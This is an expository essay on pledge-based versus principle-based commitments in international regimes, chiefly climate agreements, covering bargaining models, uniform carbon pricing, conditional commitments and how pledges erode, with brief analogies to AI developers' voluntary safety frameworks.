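# Pledge-based and principle-based commitments in international regimes

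## What separates a pledge from a commitment derived from a principle

An international regime is the body of rules, institutions and shared expectations by which states and other parties govern one issue, such as climate or trade. When membership imposes a burden, the parties have to settle how much each of them will do. In a pledge-based commitment, each party chooses for itself and announces its choice. In a principle-based commitment, the parties first agree on a rule and then apply it to each party's circumstances. The simplest such rule is a uniform common commitment, under which every party accepts the same level of one measure, such as a minimum price on carbon emissions. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft recommend this rule in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* because each party then knows that it will have to contribute only if all the others follow the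 same rule.

Environmental treaties differ in how much they leave to the parties. The convention on trade in endangered species prescribes which species to protect and requires permits for imports and exports. The Ramsar Convention on wetlands encourages "wise use" and leaves the policies to each country. Bodansky (2011), in *A Tale of Two Architectures*, calls the wildlife convention top-down and the wetlands convention bottom-up. These terms roughly correspond to principle and pledge, but he counts a commitment as top-down whenever states define its content internationally, even if they did not derive it from a rule.

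Pledges often come in rounds. In pledge and review, the parties submit pledges, undergo a review, and then submit new pledges, which supporters of the procedure expect to be stronger. Japan proposed it for climate policy in 1991, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 works this way, with each party submitting a nationally determined contribution (NDC). A pledge can also be conditional, taking effect or rising only if others act or pay. The European Union, for example, promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if the other major emitters joined a global deal.

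### Three parties and a joint cut of 40

Suppose that party A emits 100 units a year, party B 60 and party C 40, and that together they need to cut 40 units, a fifth of the total. A rule of equal percentages gives cuts of 20, 12 and 8. If the parties instead pledge cuts of 10, 6 and 2, the total is 18, which is 22 short. No party is responsible for the missing 22, because each keeps its word by cutting what it pledged. If the three had agreed on equal percentages and then made the same small cuts, A would be responsible for 10 of the missing units, B for 6 and C for 6.

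Parties that agree to adopt a rule still have to choose which one. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) describes several that negotiators and academics have proposed. Under the ability-to-pay rule, a country with a tenth of the world's income bears a tenth of the cost of all cuts. If A has an income of 400, B 500 and C 100, and a unit of emissions costs the same to cut everywhere, their cuts are 16, 20 and 4 units. Another rule gives every person an equal claim to emissions. If the populations are 45, 20 and 35 million, the three countries may emit 72, 32 and 56 of the 160 units that remain after the joint cut, which allows C 16 units more than it emits now.

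| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Cut under the pledges | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Cut under equal percentages | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| Cut under ability to pay | 16 | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| Cut under equal emissions per head | 28 | 28 | −16 | 40 |

A does best under the ability-to-pay rule, B under equal percentages and C under equal emissions per head, and each can defend its favourite as fair. The parties therefore have to bargain over the principle too. B would have to cut 8 units more under ability to pay than under equal percentages, so it has as much reason to threaten to walk out over the choice of rule as over the size of its cut.

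Lange and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the climate talks. They projected what each rule would cost four major parties in 2020, and in 2004 they asked about 1,500 people involved in climate policy which rules those parties supported. Of these, 230 took part. Among those who answered, 78 per cent saw the European Union as strongly backing the rule that polluters pay in proportion to current emissions, which was the cheapest rule for the Union. Russia also fitted the prediction. The United States did not fit it well. Ability to pay was its cheapest projected rule, but only 30 per cent thought it backed that rule, compared with 61 per cent for equal percentages. The survey measured what people believed about the parties' positions, so respondents who assumed that states argue from interest would have reported positions that matched those interests.

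Still, arguing over a rule differs from arguing over a number, because a party that wants a rule has to accept what it yields for everyone, itself included, and accept it again when incomes or emissions change. Lange and colleagues suggest that a party without a fairness argument for its position loses bargaining power. Under a pledge system, however, B can pledge 6 without giving a reason.

### Mixed forms

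Most real commitments lie between the two methods. The United Nations budget is close to the principled end. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) reaffirms that members pay broadly according to their capacity. Each share starts from national income, with adjustments for debt and for low income per head. The Assembly then sets a minimum of 0.001 per cent, a maximum of 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries, and a maximum of 22 per cent for any member. For 2025 to 2027 the United States pays exactly 22 per cent and China 20.004 per cent. The Assembly chose the 22 per cent ceiling rather than deriving it from capacity to pay, so the scale is a formula with an exception. The resolution also urges members to pay without imposing conditions, whereas conditional pledges impose them openly.

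Member states of the European Union have binding emission targets for transport, buildings, agriculture and other sectors that together produce almost 60 per cent of the Union's emissions, according to the European Commission. The European Commission (2016) proposed basing these national targets on relative income per head, then adjusting the richer states' targets according to where cuts would be cheapest. This combines two principles, fairness and cost, and somebody has to decide how far one should modify the other.

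Pledges under a collective goal lie nearer the other end. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, states adopted the aim of keeping warming to 2°C and let each developed country choose its own target, base year and accounting rules. The three-party pledges above are similar, in that anyone can calculate the gap of 22 from the common goal of 40, but no party is assigned to close it. Before the Paris conference, a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up approaches was widely discussed. C2ES (2014), an American climate policy institute, described it as a way to get both broad participation and more ambitious commitments. It was less clear what the top-down half would contain. Bodansky and Diringer (2014), in *Evolution of the International Climate Effort*, observed that the preparatory decision of 2013 called for national contributions but included little about rules to make them ambitious.

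### Legal force and the place of decision

Whether a commitment is a pledge or derives from a principle is a separate question from whether it is legally binding, as the 1992 UN climate convention shows. Article 4.1 legally obliges all parties to develop national policies and report on them, but leaves the content to each party. Bodansky describes it as a version of pledge and review. Article 4.2 gives developed countries a common but non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, from which each could calculate its own figure.

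MacKay and colleagues (2015), in *Price carbon — I will if you will*, argue that enforcement achieves nothing where parties choose their own commitments. If drivers set their own speed limits, everyone would drive at the speed they wanted and the police would have nothing to enforce. This slightly overstates the case, because a new government may want to drop a pledge that its predecessor meant sincerely, and legal force could then matter. But that force would protect only what the party had chosen to promise, so in the example, binding pledges still leave 22 units missing.

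Participants in the 2011 Durban climate summit seem to have objected less to pledges being voluntary than to how little they promised. For *Climate Change Politics through a Global Pledge-and-Review Regime* (2014), Buhr, Roth and Stigson asked participants there to rate six criticisms of the pledges then on the table, and received about 300 answers on each. The criticism that pledges were voluntary, with no binding commitment behind them, received the lowest average score, 4.7. The criticism that they fell short of the 2°C target received the highest, 6.0.

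Legal form can also vary within one agreement. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, finds that some of its provisions on the parties' contributions are mandatory and others are not. Binding force does not always strengthen a regime. In *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, Bodansky warns that it may lead states to stay out or promise less.

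A target can be binding and internationally negotiated without following from a principle. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries binding targets that states had negotiated internationally, but, as Bodansky and Diringer point out, the targets did not follow from an agreed common emissions goal. Bodansky places Kyoto towards the top-down end, while MacKay and colleagues call it a patchwork of individual commitments. Both descriptions have some merit, since states bargained over one another's targets but had no principle from which to derive them.

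An internationally agreed rule can leave much to national governments. Under the carbon price that MacKay and colleagues propose, each country would choose between taxes, tradable permits and other instruments, and would keep the revenue. Only the average price would be common. They concede that a uniform price does not by itself share the burden acceptably, and they want a fund to transfer money from rich countries to poor ones, so the parties would still have to negotiate how to share the burden.

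### The case for pledges

The main argument for pledges is that they increase participation. According to Bodansky and Diringer, the states that accepted Kyoto's initial targets produced only about a quarter of global emissions, and those that accepted second-round targets produced 14 per cent. More than 90 countries, including every major economy, made quantified pledges under the Copenhagen Accord and the subsequent Cancún Agreements. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of pledging, because Kyoto's negotiating mandate excluded new commitments for developing countries, so its coverage was partly narrow by design. The later pledges were also not legally binding, which may have attracted some governments as much as the freedom to choose their own numbers did.

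Wide participation can make up for shallow commitments. If A rejects the equal-percentage rule while B and C keep to it, B and C cut 20 units between them, hardly more than the 18 that all three had pledged. If B leaves too, only C's 8 remain. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, derives a similar trade-off from a game-theoretical model: pledging leads to smaller cuts, smaller cuts make membership less burdensome, and more countries join.

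Pledges also fit domestic politics better. Climate policy affects industry, farming, energy, transport and land use, and Bodansky argues that a government building a domestic coalition across these sectors does not need an internationally negotiated target. It can pledge what its domestic policy already supports. The parties also don't have to agree on fairness first. A, B and C may never settle whether incomes, populations or past emissions should count, but they can still start cutting 18 units.

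Supporters of internationally negotiated targets reply that climate change is a collective action problem. Each state bears the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone, so it will do little unless it can rely on others to do their part. Bodansky accepts the theory but doubts that it describes what states do. He noted in 2011 that the European Union had gone ahead with emissions trading without waiting for the United States or China, and that large developing countries seemed to prefer no deal to internationally defined limits. Apart from the Union's conditional 30 per cent offer, he saw little sign that governments would offer more in return for reciprocity. He granted that the Copenhagen pledges were inadequate but questioned whether a Kyoto-style agreement would do better. His argument rests on a single round of pledges, and he thought that a collective agreement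 might still prove necessary in the long run, so on his view pledges are valuable partly for what they lead to.

### Three claims, and what would count against them

Companies, like states, make pledges. An AI developer's voluntary commitment is a public promise about how it will build, test or release its models. The most detailed kind is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Such a commitment resembles a state's pledge because the developer writes the content itself and bears the burden of caution, while competitors and the public share the benefit. The comparison is limited because companies, unlike sovereign states, are subject to a government that can legislate for them.

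Three claims about pledging can be tested for both states and developers. One is that pledging gives parties bargaining leverage, the power to obtain better terms because others need their consent or participation. Leverage depends heavily on a party's outside option, which is what it gets if it does not join. B can announce a cut of 6 and wait for A and C to fill the gap or pay it to do more. But B can also use leverage when negotiating a rule, by refusing to join unless the others adopt equal percentages, so finding that a pledging party had leverage does not show that pledging provided it. The claim fails if parties win equally good terms when they negotiate a rule, or if the conditions they attach to their pledges do not change what others do.

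Pledging may also fragment the regime, dividing one issue among several agreements with different members, rules or norms. This claim would be weaker if regimes with agreed rules split just as often, or if the splits came before the pledges. Bodansky and Diringer mention a case that points against the claim, in which the Bush administration set up a separate forum of major economies after rejecting Kyoto. Evidence of fragmentation also does not by itself show harm. Bodansky and Diringer leave open whether the growing number of climate forums is wasteful or a workable division of labour. Sabel and Victor, writing for the Stanley Center, a policy organisation, see an advantage in how the Paris process let small groups of countries take up particular topics.

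The remaining claim concerns erosion, which is the loss of a commitment's force when the party that made it fails to perform it, rewrites it or reinterprets it. A's pledge of 10 is weak from the start, but it erodes only if A cuts 7, replaces the 10 with a 7, or moves the base year so that 7 counts as 10. Before the Paris conference, MacKay and colleagues predicted that pledge and review would not produce the upward spiral its supporters expected. Bodansky hoped that a good first experience would lead states to strengthen the regime. The claim would be weakened if parties made and fulfilled rising pledges over successive rounds, or if agreed rules lost their force just as fast. Performance alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a party that pledges what it would have done anyway can keep its pledge without changing its behaviour. MacKay and colleagues considered China's Copenhagen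 pledge an example of this.

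## Bargaining models: who gains leverage

A party that chooses its own commitment can keep it small, but it gives up any direct say over what the others commit. Whether it benefits overall depends on how the others can respond to a small pledge. Economists study this with game-theoretic models. They specify who may propose what and how much each party gains from each outcome, then work out what self-interested parties would do.

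### Pledges that everyone must accept

*A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) models the procedure that led to the Paris Agreement. All parties announce their pledges simultaneously, and each can propose only its own contribution. Each party then accepts or rejects the whole set. If all accept, the pledges take effect. If any party rejects the set, they wait for a while and start again with new pledges. Because later benefits are worth less, a party that rejects a poor set of pledges also hurts itself.

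Harstad measures contributions relative to what each party would do anyway, so a pledge of zero means business as usual. If everyone knows exactly how much delay hurts each of the others, pledging achieves nothing. A party can pledge slightly less than the others expect, because they would rather accept a small shortfall than wait. This holds for every party at every level above zero, so no stable set of pledges makes all of them better off.

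The result changes when the parties are unsure of one another's patience. A government's tolerance for delay depends on domestic politics and its other priorities, and Harstad assumes that no party learns how patient the others are until after the pledges are made. A party that lowers its pledge therefore risks facing another that is willing to wait for a better one.

In an example with two identical parties, each gains 1 from every unit the other adds, and adding x units costs a party x²/2. If both expect pledges of 0.5, each gets 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. A round of delay costs a party a tenth of that on average, or 0.0375, and the actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 0.075. If one party trims its pledge by 0.01, it saves about 0.005. The other loses 0.01 and rejects the lower pledge if its own cost of delay is below 0.01, which happens about 13 per cent of the time.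 Rejection costs the first party 0.0375 on average, so its expected loss is also about 0.005 and it gains nothing by trimming. From a pledge of 0.6, trimming would save about 0.006 and the expected loss would still be about 0.005, so the party would trim. Neither party will therefore pledge more than 0.5, although both would be better off pledging 1, which would give each of them 0.5.

Harstad's general result has the same logic. Party i pledges at most the amount that maximises, with the other pledges held fixed, the product

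U₁^wᵢ₁ × U₂^wᵢ₂ × … × Uₙ^wᵢₙ

Here Uⱼ is party j's gain over business as usual, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that party i's pledge gives to that gain. If party i's weight on its own gain is 1, its weight on party j's gain is

wᵢⱼ = (ρᵢ / ρⱼ) × fⱼ(0) × E(θᵢ | θⱼ = 0)

In this formula, ρ is a party's average impatience, and θ is a random shock with mean 1 that multiplies it. The density fⱼ(0) measures how likely party j's shock is to be near zero, which would mean that j hardly minds waiting. The last term is party i's expected shock in that case.

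Economists call such a product an asymmetric Nash product, and the terms that maximise it an asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The ordinary Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction for talks in which the parties can trade concessions, weights all parties' gains equally. In the two-party example, the ratio of impatience is 1, the density is ½ and the last term is 1, so each party gives the other's gain half the weight of its own. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* shows that identical parties give each other's gains at most half the weight of their own if their shocks are unrelated and follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution.

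The formula also shows who has leverage. If party 2 is half as impatient as party 1, party 1 gives party 2's gain a weight of 1, while party 2 gives party 1's gain a weight of only ¼. A party does well if delay hurts it little, and also if the others find its patience hard to judge, because they then offer more to be safe. Shared shocks reduce everyone's leverage. If the same events make all governments patient at once, a rejection comes when delay hurts the others least, so they have less reason to prevent it.

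The outcome is inefficient because the weights differ from pledge to pledge. If all parties chose their contributions using one common set of weights, no change could help one party without hurting another. But party 1 and party 2 each put most of the weight on themselves when choosing their own pledges, so both would gain if both pledged more. Neither can bring this about alone, because a party in this game cannot offer to raise its pledge in exchange for another party raising its own.

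Harstad considers only strategies that ignore the history of the talks, partly because countries often replace their chief negotiators. This restriction is reasonable, but much of the pessimism in his results depends on it. He proves that without it, and with little time between rounds, the parties could sustain any agreement that benefits them all, because they could punish a party that trimmed its pledge by switching to terms that are worse for it.

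The model's other assumption is that parties can veto pledges. Harstad points to Copenhagen, where objections from a few countries, led by Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, kept the conference from formally adopting the Accord. This is better evidence for a veto over a treaty than for a veto over pledges, since parties to the Paris Agreement submit new NDCs every five years without needing anyone's approval. If nobody can reject a pledge, each party in the model chooses its own without giving any weight to the other parties' gains.

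### Participation and depth

Low weights look less harmful once countries can decide whether to take part. In the dynamic version of the model in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, countries choose whether to join, then negotiate cuts for a number of years, and invest in green technology along the way. Harstad represents Kyoto-style talks, in which countries made conditional offers, by giving every member's gain the same weight, w = 1, and represents pledge and review with a lower w.

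With n identical members and the payoffs of the two-party example, each member adds w(n − 1) units. With three members, each adds 2 units and gets a payoff of 2 when w is 1, and adds 1 unit and gets a payoff of 1.5 when w is ½. Pledging therefore leaves everyone worse off if membership is fixed.

A country joins only if the extra cuts its membership prompts from the others outweigh the cost of its own. Harstad shows that this holds as long as n is no larger than 1 + 2/w. The group stops at three members when w is 1 and grows to five when w is ½. Each of the five still adds 2 units, because having more members to take into account offsets the lower weight on each. The total rises from 6 units to 10, and a member's payoff from 2 to 6. Individual cuts stay exactly the same because of the assumed cost function. If costs rise more steeply, members of the larger group each cut less but are still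 better off.

The advantage of pledging shrinks when the number of countries is limited or when some would join under any procedure. Harstad illustrates this by comparing a weight of w = 1/97, chosen because it yields 195 members, with w = 1 for Kyoto. Countries that will join in any case then prefer pledge and review only if there are at most 28 of them. Kyoto's first period had 37 countries with targets. By the second, seven countries had declined to take part and more of the world's economies had become important for climate policy, so he argues that conditions had come to favour pledging. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because he derived the 1/97 weight from the participation that the model is meant to explain.

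In the model, countries also have reason to disagree over the procedure. Uncommitted countries want the switch to pledges only if fewer than 21 countries are committed. With 21 or more, they do better by staying outside a deep agreement that others carry out. Harstad uses this to explain why developing countries wanted to keep the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted them from emissions targets.

Investing in clean energy also weakens a country's bargaining position. A country with plenty of clean energy can cut its emissions more cheaply, so others expect more from it in the next round. Harstad finds that, under either procedure, countries therefore invest less as a new round approaches, to make a small commitment easier to justify.

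Modest commitments are also easier to keep. In the simplest version, where a single defection ends cooperation for good and investment is too expensive to matter, the parties keep their word if w is no more than 2δ, where δ is the value of next period's payoffs relative to this period's. If δ is 0.4, they keep their word when w is ½ but not when it is 1. The parties to a deeper agreement then need some other deterrent to defection, such as legal force.

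### The argument for a common commitment

In *How to design climate negotiations*, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) reject individual commitments and reviews because these do not align self-interest with cooperation. A party that pledges individually tells the others "I will", so they can benefit whatever they do themselves, whereas under a common commitment it tells them "I will if you will". Cramton and colleagues base their argument on reciprocity, which they regard as the foundation of cooperation in repeated public goods games.

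Weitzman's *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014) explains how a common commitment changes what each party wants. In his plain-language explanation, reprinted in the Carbon Tax Center's *Harvard Economist Charts Escape from Kyoto* (2015), a country that faced a carbon price alone would want it as low as possible, to save on the cost of cutting emissions. If the same price applies everywhere, the country also has a reason to want it high, because a higher price makes all the other countries cut more. Weitzman calls this second motive a countervailing force against free riding.

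Weitzman also wants the parties to negotiate over a single number with a natural focal point, a value they can converge on without much discussion. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* contrasts this with national caps on emissions, where n countries have to negotiate n quantities and each wants a generous cap for itself. The contrast is fair for caps that countries negotiate one by one. But the countervailing force comes from tying the parties' levels together, which equal percentage cuts also do, since a country that argues for a higher percentage raises everyone's cut.

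### Three parties with unequal gains

Suppose parties L, M and H gain 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from each unit that anyone contributes, and contributing x units costs a party x²/2. This time x counts everything a party does, including what it would do anyway. If the parties make separate pledges and fear no rejection, each contributes until the next unit would cost it as much as it gains from that unit. They pledge 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a total of 3.

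Under a uniform level c, each unit a party adds is matched by a unit from each of the others, so it brings in three times as much as a unit pledged alone. This matching effect is Weitzman's countervailing force, and it leads the parties to prefer common levels of 1.5, 3 and 4.5, each three times the party's own pledge. With these costs, a carbon price of c would lead each party to contribute c.

| Payoffs | L | M | H | Total |
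|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pledges of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 1.375 | 2.5 | 3.375 | 7.25 |
| Uniform level of 1.5 | 1.125 | 3.375 | 5.625 | 10.125 |
| Uniform level of 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| M and H agree on 2, L stays out | 2.125 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 9.375 |
| Each doubles its separate pledge | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 11 |

At c = 1.5 the parties contribute 4.5 units in total, 50% more than under separate pledges. M gains 0.875 and H gains 2.25, but L's payoff falls from 1.375 to 1.125, because L must contribute three times what it would have pledged and was already benefiting from the other two's larger pledges. Since 1.5 is the uniform level that suits L best, L does worse under any uniform level than under separate pledges. The countervailing force affects which common level L prefers, but it does not give L a reason to accept one.

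L can therefore demand compensation for joining. It needs at least 0.25, and M and H together could pay up to 3.125 and still benefit. The amount L gets within that range depends on the bargaining.

This calculation assumes that everyone would return to separate pledges if L refused. L is in a stronger position if M and H would go ahead without it. Suppose M and H agree on a uniform level of 2 for themselves. L keeps contributing 0.5 and gets 2.125, so it now needs a payment of at least 1 to join at a level of 1.5. M and H would still do better to pay, because L's membership is worth 1.75 to them. L has leverage because it has this better outside option and nobody can make it join. The threat to go ahead without L is only just credible, though, since M would do no better in the pair than under separate pledges and might want a payment from H.

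M and H can lower L's outside option by making their agreement void unless all three join. Many treaties have a similar clause, which requires a minimum number of members for entry into force. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* points out that where this minimum binds, no member gains by leaving, because the result would be business as usual. But the clause also gives a veto to every party whose membership is needed, as Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it. Linking trade to climate policy can also make staying out less attractive. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* suggests that the main value of this link may be that it lets a coalition choose a more demanding procedure without losing many members.

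In a thought experiment, Weitzman removes the veto and has a World Climate Assembly set the common price by majority vote, with votes weighted by population. If L, M and H have equal populations, M's preferred level of 3 wins, and it also gives the highest total payoff. This matches Weitzman's finding that the vote is close to efficient when the median gain per person is close to the mean. Both are 1 here. If the gains were 0.5, 0.5 and 2, the majority would choose 1.5, although 3 would still be best overall. Weitzman offers the assembly only as a guide to what negotiations might achieve. As a sovereign state, L could stay out of it, and would have good reason to do so at a level of 3, which gives it a payoff of zero.

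L could also propose that each party double the amount it would have pledged alone. The parties would then contribute 1, 2 and 3 units, all three would gain, and nobody would need compensation. But H is now the reluctant party. Under a rule that multiplies every separate pledge by the same factor, L would like a factor of 6, M a factor of 3, and H only 2. H also gets half of what it would get at a uniform level of 3. So H has reason to hold out for a uniform level, and L for proportional contributions. As with the joint cut of 40, the parties still have leverage under an agreed rule, but they use it in choosing the rule.

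The least willing party has the same influence in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026), which models decisions by consensus, where a proposal passes unless a member vetoes it. Each member has a limit on how demanding a proposal it will let through, and the lowest limit determines what can pass, regardless of how many members are opposed. A proposer who expects a veto asks for less.

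In Van Elteren and Kleshnina's two-member example, however, using a veto lowers a member's payoff by 0.5, and the next round counts for 0.8 of the present one. A member that thinks only of the current round accepts demands of up to 0.5. If it expects a veto to end all serious cooperation, it accepts demands of up to 0.9. But the other side may not carry out the threat to end cooperation, because after a breakdown a proposer would do better to propose something modest than to keep proposing nothing. Van Elteren and Kleshnina show that limiting which proposals members may make can keep the threat credible, but this makes the talks less flexible.

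Under consensus, members content with existing arrangements have the best outside option, because those arrangements continue if negotiations fail. Antarctic Treaty records fit this pattern. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's sample of 366 working papers since 1991, the meeting that received a proposal adopted it in 80 per cent of cases when it revised existing arrangements and 38 per cent when it created new ones. Proposals for new arrangements may also have been more demanding or less well prepared, so the veto may not explain the whole difference.

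### Conditional commitment mechanisms

The parties can also have reciprocity without first agreeing on a rule. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country pass a law stating how much it will contribute depending on how much others do. The largest set of contributions that meets every country's conditions then becomes binding, without a treaty. The idea comes from an American compact under which states promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined.

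In their example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to 10 a year. B, C and D each offer 8 if the world total reaches 30. The largest cuts that satisfy every offer are 10, 8, 8 and 8, a total of 34, so all four countries are bound at once. The conditions also make D indispensable. If D offers nothing, the total can reach only 26, which releases B and C, and A then has nothing to match. The arrangement would be less fragile if B and C also matched other countries' cuts up to a limit, because D's absence could then lower the total without necessarily bringing it to zero.

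L, M and H could use the mechanism to reach the proportional outcome in the table. L offers 1 unit, M offers 2 and H offers 3, each on condition that the total reaches 6. If it doesn't, each contributes only what it would have pledged alone. If L goes back to 0.5, the total falls short, the others also reduce their contributions, and L's payoff is 1.375 instead of 2.5. This gives L a reason to contribute 1 unit that it lacked under separate pledges, and the three don't have to settle whether contributions should be uniform or proportional.

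L may still hold out while the parties are writing their conditions. If it refuses to offer more than 0.5 units, M and H could lower their threshold to 5.5 and go ahead with 2 and 3. Both would do better than under separate pledges, and L would get 2.625, slightly more than it would get by taking part. This would be wasteful, since all three would gain by moving to, say, 0.7, 2.1 and 3.1.

Heitzig and colleagues rely on a theoretical result that rules it out if the parties can communicate and coordinate their commitments. The parties then end up in the core, the set of outcomes that no group of them could improve on by acting together. The core usually contains many outcomes, some fairer than others, and the theory does not determine which one the parties will reach. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that countries able to legislate quickly may gain an advantage by setting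 the agenda.

The proposal has other weak points. It assumes that countries will comply with their own laws, and a country may amend its offer later, which automatically changes what the others owe. In simulations of a simple game, learning programs did better with the mechanism than without negotiation but missed the equilibrium that the theory predicts. Heitzig and colleagues attribute this to the learning method and describe their results in a fuller climate and economic model as mixed. The mechanism may also put countries that already act unconditionally at a disadvantage, because they have less left to bargain with.

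## Models of why pledges weaken after they are made

Bargaining determines how much a party promises, but the promise can weaken before the party has to fulfill it. Harstad's model covers open defection, but pledges can also weaken while the parties appear to be keeping them. Six mechanisms could cause this. They work at different steps, so each should leave different evidence in the record.

### Revision without consent

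A party that finds its pledge too expensive can replace it with a smaller one without anyone else's agreement. This saves money and avoids a missed target. The pledge loses force when the party changes the text, which may be years before the deadline. If a party lowers its pledge from 10 units to 7 and then cuts 7, reviewers at the end will find full compliance. The weakening is visible in the successive dated versions of the pledge, where the figure falls, the deadline moves back or the base year changes. AI developers can rewrite their frontier safety frameworks in the same way, and some have.

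At the Paris conference, some negotiators wanted a legal ban on lowering an NDC. According to C2ES (2017), others feared that a ban would lead parties to pledge less initially, or thought the agreement would last longer if a party in difficulty could adjust its pledge instead of withdrawing. The conference rejected the ban, so a party may lawfully lower its NDC, although it can expect criticism.

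It is reasonable to worry that a ban on lowering pledges would lead parties to pledge less. Suppose party A thinks it equally likely that it will manage a cut of 10 units or only 7. If it may revise its pledge, it can pledge 10 and lower the pledge to 7 if necessary, for an average cut of 8.5. Under a ban, it might pledge 7 to be safe and cut no more than that. But if A would lower its pledge even when it could manage 10, the other parties gain nothing from letting it revise.

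### Credit now, cost later

A government gets credit for a target on the day it announces it, but most of the burden of meeting it comes years later and may fall on a successor. Suppose a government gains 3 from the announcement and would later lose 5 by meeting the target or 4 in reputation by missing it. If it has a 30 per cent chance of still being in office at the deadline and ignores what happens after it leaves, it expects to lose at most 1.2 (30 per cent of 4), so it makes the pledge. At the deadline, the past credit no longer affects the decision, and whoever is in office misses the target because meeting it would mean losing 5 instead of 4.

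In one model, pledges lose force during implementation. Governments would leave the target unchanged but postpone or weaken the measures for meeting it as costs approach. Melnick and Smith (2025) point out in *Shaming Paris* that the leaders who set NDCs may no longer be in power when other countries judge the results. In December 2020 Boris Johnson's government pledged to cut British emissions to at least 68 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. Less than three years later Rishi Sunak, a prime minister from the same party, delayed the end of sales of new petrol and diesel cars and the phase-out of gas boilers.

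### Pledges that depend on rivals

A competitor that fears falling behind may promise to keep a costly safeguard only while enough rivals do the same. Its pledge then loses force when a rival drops the safeguard, even if nothing else has changed.

Suppose four AI developers, W, X, Y and Z, each run a costly safety test before releasing a model, as long as at least two of the others do. If W stops, X, Y and Z each still have two others testing, so they continue. If X then stops for its own reasons, Y and Z each have only one other developer testing, so both stop too.

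One stricter condition is enough to make a single defection spread. Suppose X tests only while all three others do. When W stops, X stops too. Too few others are then testing to meet Y and Z's threshold, so they also stop, though they would have continued if only W had stopped.

| Number of others each needs (W, X, Y, Z) | First to stop | Who follows | Still testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | W | Nobody | X, Y and Z |
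| 2, 2, 2, 2 | W and X | Y and Z | Nobody |
| 2, 3, 2, 2 | W | X, then Y and Z | Nobody |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 | W | X | Y and Z |

In the last row, Z tests whatever the others do and Y needs only one other developer to test, so both continue and the chain ends. Recovery is harder than collapse. If all four need two others and all have stopped, a developer that resumes alone meets no one's condition. Two would have to resume together and keep testing without the others before the remaining two rejoined. A false rumour that two rivals had stopped could therefore do lasting damage.

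If pledges weaken because developers respond to each other's withdrawals, several should withdraw in quick succession, each citing a rival. A shared cause, such as a sudden rise in commercial pressure, could produce the same sequence. A condition that a developer wrote down beforehand is therefore better evidence of a rival's influence than an excuse it gives afterwards.

Sometimes a pledge's condition is never met. Many developing countries make part of their climate pledges conditional on foreign finance or technology, and the cost of meeting these conditions exceeds what donors have promised. Baker and Roser (2024), in *Making and breaking promises*, call a pledge whose condition is unmet "inactive" rather than broken, so a country can have an ambitious target on record and take no action on it without being in breach.

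### Vague wording and self-reporting

A party that writes its own pledge and reports on its own performance can word the pledge loosely and choose a convenient reading later. Suppose a party expects to emit 120 units by the deadline without new policies, and pledges to stay 10 per cent below "business as usual", which means 108 units. If it later raises the forecast to 130, it can emit 117 and still claim success. The pledge weakens at the reporting stage. The evidence for this is a claim of success that depends on a baseline or definition missing from the original text, when outsiders using the original one would reach a different conclusion.

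The first NDCs left plenty of room for pledges to weaken. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg 2023) counts 32 with absolute emissions targets, 78 with targets relative to business as usual, 9 with targets relative to economic output or a similar measure, and 35 that only described policies and actions.

A pledge can be vague because the government lacks the information to know what it can achieve, or because it blurs the pledge on purpose. Tørstad and Wiborg call the first structural uncertainty and the second strategic ambiguity. An example of strategic ambiguity would be a government that thinks a 10 per cent cut is realistic but promises "10 to 20 per cent, depending on international support". In their model, uncertainty leads a government to pledge less if it fears missing its target more than it values beating it. The government may then add vagueness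 to suggest that it could do more.

One study coded 20 features of each pledge from 148 countries and compared the resulting vagueness scores with a measure of ambition. Vaguer pledges were somewhat less ambitious in all six main estimates, but only one estimate was significant at the 5 per cent level. The link was stronger in democracies. The overall pattern counts slightly against the suspicion that vague pledges are mostly inflated. It doesn't show whether governments later exploited the vagueness, because the study compared pledges as submitted and could not separate honest uncertainty from deliberate vagueness.

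### Pledges made for elections

A government may choose a pledge for its effect on the next election or the next government. Melnick and Smith model this with two parties, Green and Brown. Brown finds cutting emissions more costly than Green does, and the median voter, who decides the election, falls between them. The party in office announces a pledge. The voter predicts how each party would respond to the pledge, then votes based on that and other issues. The winner decides how much to cut, and other countries shame it if it falls short of the pledge.

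Every unit that the country cuts is worth 1 to each of these players, and cutting a units costs λa²/2, where λ is higher for those who find cuts more costly. Without a pledge, a party cuts 1/λ. If other countries observe its cuts exactly and shaming costs it σ, it honours any pledge up to

(1 + √(2λσ)) / λ

Above that level it prefers to cut 1/λ and accept the shame.

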